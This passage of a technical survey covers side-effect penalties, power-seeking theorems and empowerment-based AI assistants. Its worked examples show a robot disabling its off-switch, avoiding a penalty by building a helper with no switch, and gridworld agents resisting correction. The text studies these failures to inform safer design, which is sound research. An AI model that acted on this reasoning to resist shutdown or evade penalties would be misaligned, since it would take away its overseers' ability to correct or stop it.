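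Lindner and colleagues note that the problem gets worse as agents get better at prediction. A simple agent doesn't foresee that switching on a fan will change next month's weather, so it isn't penalized for the change. A very good forecaster is penalized for every such consequence and may do best by not acting at all. They suggest comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the action, averaged over all the small disturbances that the agent doesn't control. Switching on a fan would then make almost no difference to the chance of rain. They knew of no method that did this.

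### How much each state counts

Krakovna and colleagues' proposal to give states different weights is of limited help. Take the paper cup and the urn with a grandmother's ashes, and suppose there are four states because each object is either intact or destroyed. With equal weights, destroying either object has a penalty of 0.5. Now suppose the owner cares a great deal about the urn and not at all about the cup, so the designer gives the two states with an intact urn a weight of 0.45 each and the other two 0.05 each. Destroying the urn now has a penalty of 0.9, but crushing the cup still has a penalty of 0.5.

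If the owner doesn't care about the cup, its two conditions, intact and crushed, should get equal weight, and crushing it always makes one of them unreachable. No set of weights that is neutral about the cup can make the urn count more than twice as much as the cup. The designer can remove the cup from the state description, or use a goal such as "urn intact, cup in any condition", which attainable utility preservation allows. Both options require someone to know that the urn matters and the cup doesn't.

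Researchers disagree about how much of this knowledge an agent could learn by itself. In the discussion under her post, Vika argues that hitting a pedestrian removes more options than making a pigeon fly away. Koen Holtman then asks how a penalty for lost options could reflect what people think about running over one person, several pigeons or several cats. Vika answers that agents might learn such distinctions by observing how people have arranged the world. Turner expects that agents will need explicit information about what things are. He adds that an agent may be too far away for a loss to affect it much. If it causes a vase to break on the other side of the planet, its own ability to achieve goals hardly changes.

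People can also supply the missing information directly. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) describes a robot that dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because its designer never thought about rugs. People then approve or correct the robot's actions, or demonstrate better ones. The robot uses this feedback to learn to predict how bad an action is, including in states nobody commented on, and plans a new route.

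This is a sensible way to protect a rug, but it has the same weaknesses as the learned failure sets in control engineering. The state has to include whether there is a rug under the box, the people giving feedback have to notice the dirt, and the robot can learn only after it has started work. Saisubramanian and colleagues restrict their method to harms that are undesirable but not catastrophic, and they assume that the harm appears immediately after the action. A penalty learned from people's feedback fits their values better than a count of states, but it no longer covers harms that nobody has thought of.

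### Setting the penalty weight

Suppose the house robot has to cross the house, where it loses 4 points by going around the vase, and fry an egg, which earns it 4.5 points. If the states also record whether the egg is whole, there are 80 in which the robot can still act, plus two final states, "fallen down the stairs" and "switched off", that record neither the egg nor the vase. Breaking either object therefore puts 40 of the 82 states out of reach, a relative reachability penalty of 40/82, or about 0.488. If the robot is penalized once for each loss, it spares the vase only when the penalty weight β is above 4/0.488, or about 8.2, and fries the egg only when β is below 4.5/0.488, or about 9.2.

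A careful designer might start with a high weight and lower it until the robot does something useful. With the weights that Krakovna and colleagues tried in 2018, the designer would go from 300 to 100, 30, 10 and 3. At 10 the robot still does not fry the egg, and at 3 it fries the egg and walks through the vase. Lindner and colleagues warn of this jump from inaction to damage. Smaller steps would help here. But if the egg were worth only 3 points, no weight would work for both jobs, and the designer would have to reconsider how much the egg is worth compared with a short detour.

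For the 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues chose the highest weight that still let the agent earn the full task reward, or 90% of it for agents with neural networks. They did this without looking at the hidden score, and the rule requires no knowledge of the side effects. But it assumes that the task is worth whatever damage it makes unavoidable. If the robot can only finish by breaking the urn, a designer following the rule will lower the weight until the robot breaks it.

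Saisubramanian and colleagues replace the weight with an allowance, which they call *slack*. The designer sets how much task reward the robot may give up, and the robot avoids as much harm as it can within that limit. An owner may accept a slightly slower delivery to keep the rug clean, but not one that takes ten times as long. The allowance is easier to choose than β because people don't have to compare seconds with dirt on a common scale, but it still gives the task priority over the rug.

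### Harms that leave options open

No choice of β helps if the measure doesn't capture the harm. Suppose a care robot grips a patient's arm too hard and hurts them for a minute without leaving a mark. This removes no options, so undiscounted relative reachability gives a penalty of zero. Adding "patient in pain" to the state description changes nothing, because the patient can still return to a state without pain. The designer could add the patient's memories to the state description, but then a pleasant conversation would be just as irreversible as the pain.

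Disclosing private data closes options, because once the robot has told a neighbour about its owner's illness, it can't reliably make the neighbour forget. If the state description includes what the neighbour knows, the robot can no longer reach about half of all states, as when it breaks the vase. But telling the neighbour that the dishwasher has finished rules out just as many. If the state description covers only physical objects, neither disclosure makes any state unreachable. Attainable utility has a similar gap unless one of the auxiliary goals depends on the secret, because revealing it hardly affects how well the robot can do unrelated tasks such as carrying boxes.

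Whether an agent causes harm through inaction depends on what "doing nothing" means. Suppose a hospital replaces a night nurse with a monitoring robot, and a patient stops breathing while the robot stands still. Compared with a world in which the robot takes no action (the inaction baseline), it has changed nothing and gets no penalty, but compared with a world in which the hospital never bought it, the patient has died because the nurse was no longer there. Vika defends the inaction baseline by arguing that if nobody deploys an agent and someone dies in the meantime, the death isn't part of the agent's impact. That seems right for a laundry robot in the next room, but not for a robot that took over a nurse's job.

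A penalty can also treat a harmless act as a very large impact. In another of the test cases, a system makes breakfast for a voter who will decide an election. Without the system, the voter would eat apricots and choose Alice. Biscuits would make him happier, but he would then choose Bob. Cooking biscuits is ordinary, but it rules out every future in which Alice wins, so most penalties would make the system serve apricots. Lindner and colleagues give an example in which a penalty fails to distinguish harmless acts from harmful ones. An agent running a chemical plant is penalized for each kilogram of waste, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Raising β would only make the agent shut the plant down.

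### Keeping correction possible

Defenders can accept most of these examples, because they don't claim to measure everything people value. Turner and colleagues argued that the aim is to leave designers able to correct their mistakes. If the care robot hurts a patient on Monday, the hospital can change the robot's reward function on Tuesday. In the discussion under Vika's post, Turner separates two purposes of such penalties: stopping a very capable agent from gaining power in catastrophic ways, and preventing ordinary side effects such as broken vases. He gives priority to stopping power-seeking because he thinks that preventing side effects is hopeless without it, at least for a superhuman agent. He also hopes that stopping power-seeking doesn't require detailed knowledge of what people care about.

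This is a good answer for a robot whose mistakes are visible and limited. It is weaker for the disclosed illness, because no later correction can undo the disclosure, and it offers little to the patient who was in pain on Monday. It also changes the standard for success, so that an agent could cause many temporary harms and still meet the standard as long as its owner can still correct it.

Measuring harm more completely requires human preferences. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, also compare the world with an agent to a world where nobody deploys it, but they score both by what the designer actually wants. The pain, the disclosure and the missing nurse would all count. To distinguish a catastrophe from minor harm such as a broken vase, they add a second reference point, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. In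 the building game *Minecraft*, this could be a world of random blocks where a city used to be. In one small gridworld, the value without an agent is 7.8 and the value of the unrelated course of events is 0, so an agent that scores 3.9 has destroyed half of the value at stake. The definition is meant for analysing risk, and an agent can't use it as a penalty unless it already has the designer's preferences, which nobody has managed to write down.

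An option penalty therefore replaces the list of harms with other decisions, some of which need the same knowledge in a less obvious form:

| Decision | Listing unsafe states | Preserving options |
|---|---|---|
| Which harms matter | The failure set, from experts, demonstrations, instructions or labelled pictures | No list, but weights or auxiliary goals if some losses matter more than others |
| What a state records | Enough to recognise each failure and predict its approach | Everything worth protecting, without trivial detail |
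| What the agent must be able to predict | How the machine moves and how bad disturbances can get | What stays attainable after each action, and what happens by default |
| What to compare with | Nothing | A baseline, and a safe default action where doing nothing is dangerous |
| Which changes to charge for | Entering the failure set, if the designer uses a penalty | Losses only, or gains as well |
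| How to trade safety against the task | A hard limit, a tolerated risk or a large enough penalty | A penalty weight that prevents damage but still lets the agent work |

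## When preserving options becomes seeking power

Shutting down the robot in the house cuts it off from 41 of its 42 states, as many as a fall down the stairs does. If the robot is penalized for losing options, it may therefore have a reason to stop its owner from pressing the off-switch. That would defeat much of the penalty's purpose, since its defenders want the owner to remain able to correct the robot's mistakes. Even an agent without this penalty can have a reason to avoid shutdown, because almost any task is easier to do while the machine is running.

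### Averaging over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They draw a reward function R at random from a distribution D, calculate the best value that any policy could achieve for it from state s, and average the results:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

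Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front turns a total over all future steps into an average per step, so the measure stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Their main example is an agent that stands between two rooms. It can go left, go right or shut down, and it can't come back from any of these. Each room has two corners. In the right-hand room the agent can stay in either corner for as long as it likes. In the left-hand room it can stay in only one of them and has to leave the other after a single step. With random rewards between 0 and 1, the states compare as follows:

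| State | POWER | POWER when γ is close to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Left-hand room, in the corner where the agent can stay | (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ) | 0.58 |
| Right-hand room, in either corner | 2/3 | 0.67 |

A single random reward averages 1/2, and the higher of two random rewards averages 2/3. The left-hand room falls between these values because an agent that prefers the restless corner can be there only every other step.

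In the house, the average rewards we calculated earlier for random goals are the robot's POWER when γ is close to 1. Its POWER is about 0.98 at the start and 0.5 once it can't leave its current state. With the switch disabled, the robot can still reach 21 states, so its POWER is 21/22, or about 0.95. These values depend on D. If every goal in D rewarded only shutdown, the switched-off state would have the most POWER.

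### Why most goals favour open options

The theorem of Turner and colleagues compares two actions at a fork, going left and going right. Suppose the futures that follow from going right include a copy of the futures that follow from going left, once we swap some states in pairs. Going right then *tends* to lead to at least as much POWER and to be optimal at least as often. Here "tends" means that if we redistribute any reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way, at least as many of these arrangements favour right as favour left.

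The proof swaps the reward of each left-hand state with that of its counterpart on the right. If an arrangement of rewards makes left strictly better, the swapped arrangement makes right strictly better. Every arrangement that favours left therefore has a partner that favours right, so the arrangements favouring left can never outnumber those favouring right. Sometimes more arrangements favour right, because the right-hand room has a second corner to stay in and the left-hand room does not.

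Many ordinary choices don't meet the theorem's conditions. The claim about POWER applies only if the agent can't return to the fork after going left. The claim about optimal actions applies only if the agent has no other way to reach the states behind either action. The robot in the house can reach every cell whether it first steps left or right, so the theorem doesn't apply to that step.

Shutdown does meet the conditions. Suppose the owner is about to press the switch, and the robot can either wait or disable it. Waiting leads only to the "switched off" state, while disabling the switch lets the robot reach 21 others: ten positions with the vase whole, the same ten with the vase broken, and the bottom of the stairs. With unlimited time, waiting is better only if "switched off" has a higher reward than all 21 other states. If the 22 rewards all differ, this is true in one out of every 22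 ways of arranging them among the states, so disabling the switch is better in about 95% of arrangements. This figure depends on counting every arrangement equally, but not on how large the rewards are.

Turner and colleagues prove a broader version for agents that maximise their average reward over unlimited time. Such agents tend not to end up in any one state if they could stay in others, so they tend to avoid a shutdown state they could never leave. In the video game *Pac-Man*, for instance, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the nearest ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own score. This is because death leads only to a "game over" screen, while a living player can still reach thousands of situations.

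The optimal action is not always the one that seeks POWER. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the agent chooses between a route that keeps three final states reachable (POWER 3/4) and one that keeps only two of them reachable (POWER 2/3). The route with more options takes longer to reach the two shared states, so it is optimal only for the one-third of random goals that favour the extra state. The theorem is therefore not true by definition.

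It also covers less than its title suggests, because it assumes an agent that acts optimally in a finite world it observes completely. Trained agents are rarely optimal and seldom see everything. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they state that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) relaxes the assumption of optimality and extends the results to "retargetable" decision procedures, which pursue different outcomes when someone changes a setting such as the goal. He shows that a larger share of settings lead to power-seeking when more power is at stake. The thesis also presents AUP, but Turner writes that he has no approach that reliably prevents agents from seeking power.

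### Gaining options, losing them and changing them

In these theorems, the agent values options only as a means to some other goal. A designer who makes options part of the reward gives the agent a more direct motive, and small differences in the reward formula change what that motive is.

The future-task reward without a baseline, much like POWER, rewards an agent for having options, and it led an agent to take the diner's sushi. Krakovna and colleagues had expected the same problem with agents that maximise *empowerment*, an older measure of an agent's control over its future states. Such an agent would avoid irreversible damage, but it would also interfere with changes that other people make.

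A *decrease-only* penalty charges for lost options and ignores gained ones. An *absolute* penalty charges for both:

| Effect of an action, compared with the baseline | Reward for options | Decrease-only penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options lost | Discouraged | Discouraged | Discouraged |
| Options gained | Encouraged | No effect | Discouraged |

A decrease-only penalty gives the agent no reason to collect options for their own sake, but its task may give it one, and the penalty doesn't discourage it from acting on that reason. AUP therefore uses an absolute penalty, which counts increases as well as decreases. Turner and colleagues describe a factory robot that foresees its own shutdown and hides from the staff. Hiding improves its prospects on nearly every auxiliary goal compared with being off, so a decrease-only penalty would not deter it.

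### The off-switch in the house

In the house example, suppose the penalty weight β is 10 and each penalty applies once. The owner is on the way to the switch, so the robot must either allow the shutdown or disable the switch before the owner reaches it.

Suppose the penalty compares the outcome with the starting state, from which the robot could reach all 42 states. Shutdown puts 41 of them out of reach, for a penalty of 10 × 41/42, or 9.76 points. Disabling the switch puts 21 out of reach (the 20 in which the switch works, plus the state "switched off"), for a penalty of 5 points. The robot therefore loses 4.76 fewer points if it disables the switch. It has no task and no reward to earn, so the penalty alone makes it resist. An absolute penalty gives the same result as a decrease-only one, because a robot that starts with every state within reach has none to gain.

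The result changes if the penalty compares the robot's action with doing nothing. If the robot does nothing, the owner switches it off, and "switched off" is the only state it can reach. Allowing the shutdown therefore incurs no penalty. If the robot disables the switch, it can no longer reach that state but can reach 21 others. A decrease-only penalty counts only the lost state and comes to 10 × 1/42, or 0.24 points, while an absolute penalty counts all 22 changes and comes to 5.24 points.

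| Penalty | Cost of allowing shutdown | Cost of disabling the switch | Disabling pays if the task is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, either kind | 9.76 | 5.00 | Anything, even nothing |
| Shutdown as the default, decrease-only | 0 | 0.24 | More than 0.24 |
| Shutdown as the default, absolute | 0 | 5.24 | More than 5.24 |

With shutdown as the default, the penalty no longer gives the robot a motive to resist. The task still does, and the penalty only deducts points for resisting. If a delivery is worth 50 points, the designer would have to raise β above about 95 to protect the switch. At that weight, the robot would lose about 47 points for the options it gives up by breaking an egg, so it would never fry one to earn 4.5 points.

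An absolute penalty also deters a robot from switching itself off when nobody has asked it to. The robot would lose 41 states by pressing its own switch on an ordinary afternoon when it would otherwise have stayed on. Turner and colleagues wanted an agent that accepts shutdown but doesn't seek it, because an agent that sought shutdown would be useless.

### What the gridworld agents did

Turner and colleagues built a gridworld called Correction to test this. The agent earns 1 point for reaching a goal square, but unless it disables its off-switch within two steps, the episode ends before it can get there. The best outcome is therefore that it leaves the switch alone and fails at its task. Krakovna and colleagues tested their own penalties in the same kind of environment:

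| Penalty | Baseline | Krakovna and colleagues | Turner and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decrease-only, relative reachability | Inaction | Disabled the switch | Disabled the switch |
| Decrease-only, attainable utility | Inaction | Disabled the switch | – |
| Decrease-only, attainable utility | Stepwise inaction | – | Disabled the switch |
| Absolute, relative reachability | Inaction | Left it alone | – |
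| Absolute, attainable utility | Inaction | Left it alone | Left it alone |
| Absolute, attainable utility (full AUP) | Stepwise inaction | – | Left it alone |
| Absolute, attainable utility | Starting state | Left it alone | Disabled the switch |

When the penalty compares outcomes with inaction, the two groups' results agree with each other and with the calculation for the house. Agents with decrease-only penalties disable the switch, and agents with absolute penalties leave it alone. The agreement is some evidence for the result, since the groups wrote their own code and used different formulas. But the task reward was fixed, and in the house a more valuable task would have reversed the result for the absolute penalty. The task's value matters for AUP too. Turner and colleagues prove that multiplying both the task reward and λ by the same number leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged,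 so making the task ten times as valuable has the same effect as dividing λ by ten.

Full AUP passed only because it predicts several steps ahead. A simpler version, which learned without a model of the world and compared each action only with skipping that one action, disabled the switch. Turner and colleagues explain why with a single auxiliary goal that gives 1 point for every step the agent stays on. If the agent skips one action, it can still disable the switch at the next step, so disabling it now appears to gain just 1 point. Compared with being shut down, disabling the switch gains 1/(1 − γ) points, which is 250 at their discount factor γ of 0.996.

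The conflict in the bottom row needs an explanation. Krakovna and colleagues' agents with a starting-state baseline all left the switch alone, "probably because this is an irreversible action". But shutdown is irreversible too, and in the house it loses almost twice as many states as disabling the switch does.

The likeliest reason is that shutdown ended the episode. Their penalty applies at every step, and an agent whose episode has ended pays nothing more. Imagine that the house robot has 18 steps left when it either loses power or disables the switch, with the starting state as the baseline and β = 10:

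| How the penalty applies | Total cost of shutdown | Total cost of disabling the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Once | 9.76 | 5 |
| At every step, and "switched off" is a state like any other | 175.7 | 90 |
| At every step, but shutdown ends the run | 9.76 at most | 90 |

The penalty favours shutdown only in the last case. In this example, whether the robot resists its owner depends on how an episode ends, which the designer may regard as a detail of the software. Krakovna and colleagues also warn that their results for the inaction baseline don't carry over to the gridworld of Leike and colleagues, where interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

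In Correction, however, shutdown also ends the episode, and the starting-state version of AUP disabled the switch anyway. Differences in how the penalties were calculated could account for this. Before each action, Turner and colleagues' planning agents predicted what they could still achieve up to the ninth step. An approaching shutdown reduced those predictions to zero, so the agents were penalized for the loss while they were still running. Krakovna and colleagues' starting-state agents compared only the present state with the start.

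The penalty weights also differed. Turner and colleagues fixed λ at 0.67. Reaching the goal earned the agent 1 point but also ended the episode and incurred the full penalty of λ, leaving a net gain of 0.33 points. They found that the starting-state version spared the switch only when λ was above 1, where reaching the goal loses points overall. Krakovna and colleagues instead chose their weights by the hidden score, which counted a disabled switch as a failure, so if any of the weights they tried protected the switch, they would have found it. Neither group tested which of these differences mattered, so the safe conclusion is that a starting-state baseline protects an off-switch only under conditions that a designer could easily get wrong.

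### The cost of penalising gains

An absolute penalty punishes the robot for increasing the number of states it can reach as much as for decreasing it. Suppose the vase in the house is sliding off its shelf and the robot could catch it. Catching it would keep all 42 states within reach, 20 more than the 22 that would remain if the robot did nothing and the vase broke. With β = 10, the robot would lose 4.76 points for catching the vase, the same as for knocking a safe vase to the floor. Under a decrease-only penalty, it would lose no points for the catch.

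Krakovna and colleagues note this disadvantage in general terms, saying that penalising every difference makes it harder for an agent to bring about changes that people want. When the robot catches the vase or disables the switch, it prevents an event that would have removed its options. Counting options therefore can't distinguish a fall that the owner would want to prevent from a shutdown that the owner has chosen.

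The robot could also get around the penalty by building a helper that has no off-switch and will finish the delivery. The owner then switches the first robot off, as would have happened anyway. The first robot can do nothing after shutdown with or without the helper, so its own options have hardly changed, but the delivery goes on. If the state description also recorded whether the helper existed, there would be 84 states, and an absolute penalty would count two of them, one lost and one gained. At β = 10 that is a penalty of 0.24 points, compared with 5.24 for disabling the switch. AUP would give no penalty if shutdown ended the episode, because every auxiliary value would be zero whether or not the helper existed.

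Building the helper earns the first robot reward only if its reward function still counts a delivery that happens after shutdown. But a helper could also fetch tools and open doors for the task while refusing every other request from the first robot, whose scores on the auxiliary goals would then stay roughly the same. The penalty misses this because it measures only what one machine can do. A designer could measure what the robot and its helpers can do together, but would then have to decide what counts as a helper. A second robot obviously does, but it is less clear whether a thermostat that the robot has reprogrammed does, or a neighbour it has persuaded to carry the box.

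### Objections to the theorems

Philosophers have mainly criticised the use of the power-seeking theorems to support a much larger claim, that AI agents with almost any goal would disempower humanity. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, breaks that claim into steps. Power may be useful for many goals, but an agent with several goals won't necessarily pursue it, and an agent that does pursue it may want only a little. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

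Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes a similar distinction between what is useful to have and what is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would be useful to him, but he doesn't value it more than the time it would take to earn. An agent that wanted only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by hoarding resources first. Gallow then asks which acts would be rational for an agent with randomly chosen desires. He finds a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, preserve the agent's present desires, or give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival or resources.

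Gallow's result contradicts the house example less than it seems to. He allows that keeping choices open and staying alive can coincide in particular decisions. They coincide in the house because a robot that stays on has 21 states to choose from. His result counts against treating survival as a goal that agents would share in every situation.

Thorstad's most interesting objection concerns how the theorem counts states. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does something like counting sheep. It can move freely within Dreamland but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. In the house, we could replace "switched off" with 100 kinds of sleep. A robot whose owner is about to press the switch would then choose between 100 sleep states and 21 others, and a random goal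 would favour sleep 100 times out of 121, or about 83%.

Thorstad concludes that defenders of the theorem face a dilemma. If agents would enter Dreamland, the danger is easy to remove. If they would recognise a hundred kinds of sleep as equivalent to one, then we can learn little about what agents will do by counting states. An agent with a real task would surely treat them as equivalent, since a robot delivering a box gains nothing from having more kinds of sleep to choose from.

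For an agent with a state-counting penalty, though, Dreamland should work. With 100 kinds of sleep, the house has 141 states. If β = 10 and the baseline is the starting state, the penalty for shutdown is now 41/141 of 10 points, or 2.91, while the penalty for disabling the switch is 120/141 of 10 points, or 8.51. The robot that resisted shutdown under this penalty now accepts it, although only the designer's description of being off has changed. This is convenient for a designer who thinks of it, but it also means that whether the robot lets its owner shut it down depends on an arbitrary choice about how finely to divide states.

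Thorstad also objects that an agent acts on the rewards it has, not on rearrangements of them. If its rewards favour shutdown, it will shut down, no matter how many rearrangements would have favoured staying on. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, acknowledging that their count treats all arrangements equally, although in practice some are more likely than others and designers try to choose good reward functions. They add that a reward function without bad incentives may be hard to find.

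Defenders of the idea that AI agents tend to seek power have tried to separate what is sound in it from the exaggerations. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) restates the idea in more general terms than the theorems and argues that it contains an important truth. But the paper concedes that in many situations an agent's options can't be ranked by any useful notion of power, so a tendency to seek power doesn't help predict what the agent will do.

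*The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) makes an argument that doesn't depend on counting goals. If a goal takes time to achieve, an interruption before the end makes success less likely, whatever the goal is. An agent therefore has an incentive to make human intervention less likely, provided that it regards its goal as settled and sees no value in being corrected. Sincere concern for human welfare wouldn't remove this incentive, because the agent can make intervention less likely without hurting anyone, for example by making itself indispensable. Clark's argument gives the direction of the incentive but not its size, and he accepts that it therefore isn't a prediction. Size matters because a penalty can outweigh the incentive. In the house example, a delivery worth 1 point gives the robot a reason to disable the switch, but an absolute penalty of 5.24 points outweighs it.

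Clark's proviso also suggests a remedy. An agent that is uncertain about its goal may prefer to let people intervene, because it can learn something about what they want from their decision to switch it off. This depends on the agent being well calibrated and on the people acting reasonably.

Most of this debate is about goals that nobody chose deliberately, so it gives little reassurance to someone who builds an option penalty. In the starting-state version, the designer has written the motive into the reward function, and the 4.76 points follow from that function whether or not agents with other goals would seek power.

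It is less certain how well the theory describes trained models. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) cites a 2023 experiment, on models now several generations old, in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. It also warns that punishing such behaviour might only teach a model to seek power where nobody is watching. Thorstad offers evidence on the other side. He told GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, to imagine that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, and it refused to give people tumours for research. This shows that the model could identify what people would object to, but Turner's thesis had already pointed out that a system can know what people want without acting on it. A chat reply also doesn't settle how an agent would behave with a task to finish.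 In August 2026, Clark still described it as an open question whether trained frontier systems internally represent shutdown as undesirable.

### When a safety filter resists shutdown

The usual kind of failure set creates no comparable motive. As long as the robot stays out of the doomed set, the number of states it can reach doesn't affect the filter. If the designer lists only the fall down the stairs as a failure, the filter won't stop the owner from switching the robot off, since a robot that is off can no longer fall.

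The designer may also have good reason to list "unable to move" as a failure, since a robot that runs out of battery in a doorway is a nuisance and a drone whose motors stop in the air is dangerous. But a switched-off robot can't move either, so the recursion would work backwards from shutdown as it does from a crash. Under worst-case assumptions, it would treat the owner as a disturbance. As the owner walked towards the switch, the filter would override whatever the robot was doing and make it disable the switch while there was still time.

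Here the filter would be worse than the penalty. An absolute penalty makes the robot in the house accept shutdown unless its task is worth more than 5.24 points, while the filter, as a hard constraint, would make it resist even for no reward. However, the filter's mistake is easier to find because it is a single entry in a list that people can read. The designer can change the entry to "unable to move, unless the owner switched it off", as long as the state description records who pressed the switch.

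## Preserving people's options instead of the agent's

The measures described so far count the states the agent can still reach, so switching off the robot in the house counts as a loss of 41 states. But after that, the owner can still walk into every room and has a vase to keep or break. Counting the owner's options instead might protect the vase without giving the robot a reason to avoid being switched off. Several groups have designed agents around this idea, many of them using a measure that is older than the work on side effects.

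### Empowerment

*Empowerment* measures how much an actor's choices can influence what happens next. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv defined it in 2005 as

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)}\ I(A;\,S')$$

A is the actor's sequence of actions over the next few steps and S′ is the state at the end. I is their *mutual information*, the average number of bits someone learns about one by seeing the other. The maximum is over all the ways the actor could choose its actions. If nothing happens by chance, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of end states the actor can reach. With enough steps, the robot in the house starts with an empowerment of log₂ 42, or about 5.4 bits. This falls to 4.5 bits after it breaks the vase and to zero after a fall.

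Amodei and colleagues considered penalising an agent's own empowerment, to keep it out of positions from which it could do a lot of damage. They concluded that this wouldn't quite work, because empowerment measures how precisely an agent can control the world, not how large its effects are. A button that cuts the power to a million homes gives the agent only one bit of empowerment. The penalty could even encourage damage, since smashing a vase lowers an agent's empowerment by removing the choice of smashing it later. It would probably also make agents less useful, since *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) found that language-model agents with more empowerment tend to do better at their tasks.

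Rewarding an agent for its own empowerment brings back the motive for self-preservation. *Scaling Empowered Agents* (Ji, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with this kind of reward. It lists gathering resources, altering the environment and survival among the behaviours that theory predicts and that can be studied with its method. In the game *Crafter*, an agent built itself a house.

Krakovna and colleagues found that penalising only a loss of empowerment compared with a baseline can miss a swap, in which one state goes out of reach and another comes within reach, just as a count of options doesn't show which of their two vases is broken. This weakness remains when we measure people's empowerment. A robot that gives away your bicycle and brings home a rowing boat may leave you with as many bits of empowerment as before.

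### Returning the key

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, avoid swaps of this kind, at least in part, by looking at particular goals that others may have. When their agent finishes its task in state s′, it earns an extra reward of

$$\gamma\,\alpha_2 \sum_{V} P(V)\, V(s')$$

Each V is a value function that somebody else might have, and P(V) is its probability. The *caring coefficient* α₂ sets how much other people's prospects count compared with the agent's own reward.

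They tested the idea in a gridworld where two agents each have to make a box in a factory. There is only one key to the factory. In the version below, both agents move at the same time, so the first agent receives a share of the second agent's reward at every step instead of a bonus at the end:

| Caring coefficient | What the first agent does | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
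| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| Between 1/90 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the second agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The first agent loses 1 point by returning the key but saves the second agent 90, so even a tiny coefficient is enough to make it return the key. Letting the second agent go first only moves 8 points from the first agent to the second.

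An agent with this reward does others favours as well as avoiding harm to them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues therefore propose a variant that replaces V(s′) with the smaller of V(s′) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. The agent then loses reward for making somebody worse off but gains nothing for making them better off. In one example, several agents play with a doll in turn, and the first decides where to leave it. With the original reward, it moves the doll closer to most of the others. With the variant, it puts the doll back where it was, because moving it would make things harder for one of them.

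This variant is the closest counterpart to a decrease-only penalty. Because its baseline is the starting state, the agent also loses reward for changes it didn't cause. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues add that the agent might still do damage and then just enough good to offset it. They also leave open where a realistic set of value functions would come from. In the gridworld, the agent has to know that others may want to make boxes, which is much more knowledge than a penalty for lost states requires.

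### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant that tries to infer what someone wants can guess wrong and help with the wrong thing. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that the assistant instead increase the person's control over their surroundings, called empowerment. Calculating empowerment in continuous environments takes too much computation, so the paper uses a substitute based on how widely outcomes vary when the person acts at random. The method succeeded in some situations where goal inference failed because the goal was ambiguous or missing from the list of candidates. The paper also tested the method with people who shared control of a simulated machine with the assistant.

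*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis et al., 2024) uses *effective empowerment*, the mutual information between what the person actually does and what happens later. A neural network can estimate this by learning to distinguish the future that followed an action from futures taken from other runs. If it can't distinguish them, the person's actions are making little difference.

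Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, applied the idea to assistants that complete a programmer's code. They reasoned that a programmer has little empowerment while typing something predictable, so the assistant should write the predictable part and stop at the next real decision. To make training examples, they cut human-written programs off at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely each continuation was. They trained the assistant to write the longest continuation whose overall probability stayed above a threshold. If the next four pieces of text have probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the running products are 0.95, 0.86, 0.68 and 0.21. With a threshold of 0.5, the assistant would write the first three pieces and leave the fourth to the programmer.

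In a study with 18 people, participants preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time. It made 38% fewer suggestions, but participants accepted them 31% more often and later deleted 26% less of the text they had accepted. When a language model played the programmer, the success rate on difficult problems was on average 192% higher with this assistant than with one trained by ordinary imitation.

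These are good results for an assistant that interrupts less, but they provide little evidence about side effects, because the training never measures what the programmer can still do afterwards. An agent that deletes files or changes a database could remove many options while writing predictable code.

In *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, Heitzig and Potham (2025) trained a robot in a gridworld where a locked door separates a person from part of the grid. The robot earned reward only for increasing the number of places the person could reach. In all five training runs, it fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved out of the way, without ever learning where the person wanted to go. This is a nice demonstration, but it involves only one person, and nobody had a reason to keep the door locked.

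### Which options are worth counting

Suppose a robot can give someone either a panel of 20 coloured lights or a key to eight rooms. The lights can form about a million patterns, so they provide 20 bits of empowerment, compared with 3 bits for the key. A robot that maximises empowerment would choose the lights, even for a person who only wants to get into the rooms. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that such cases exist and that the mistake can be arbitrarily large.

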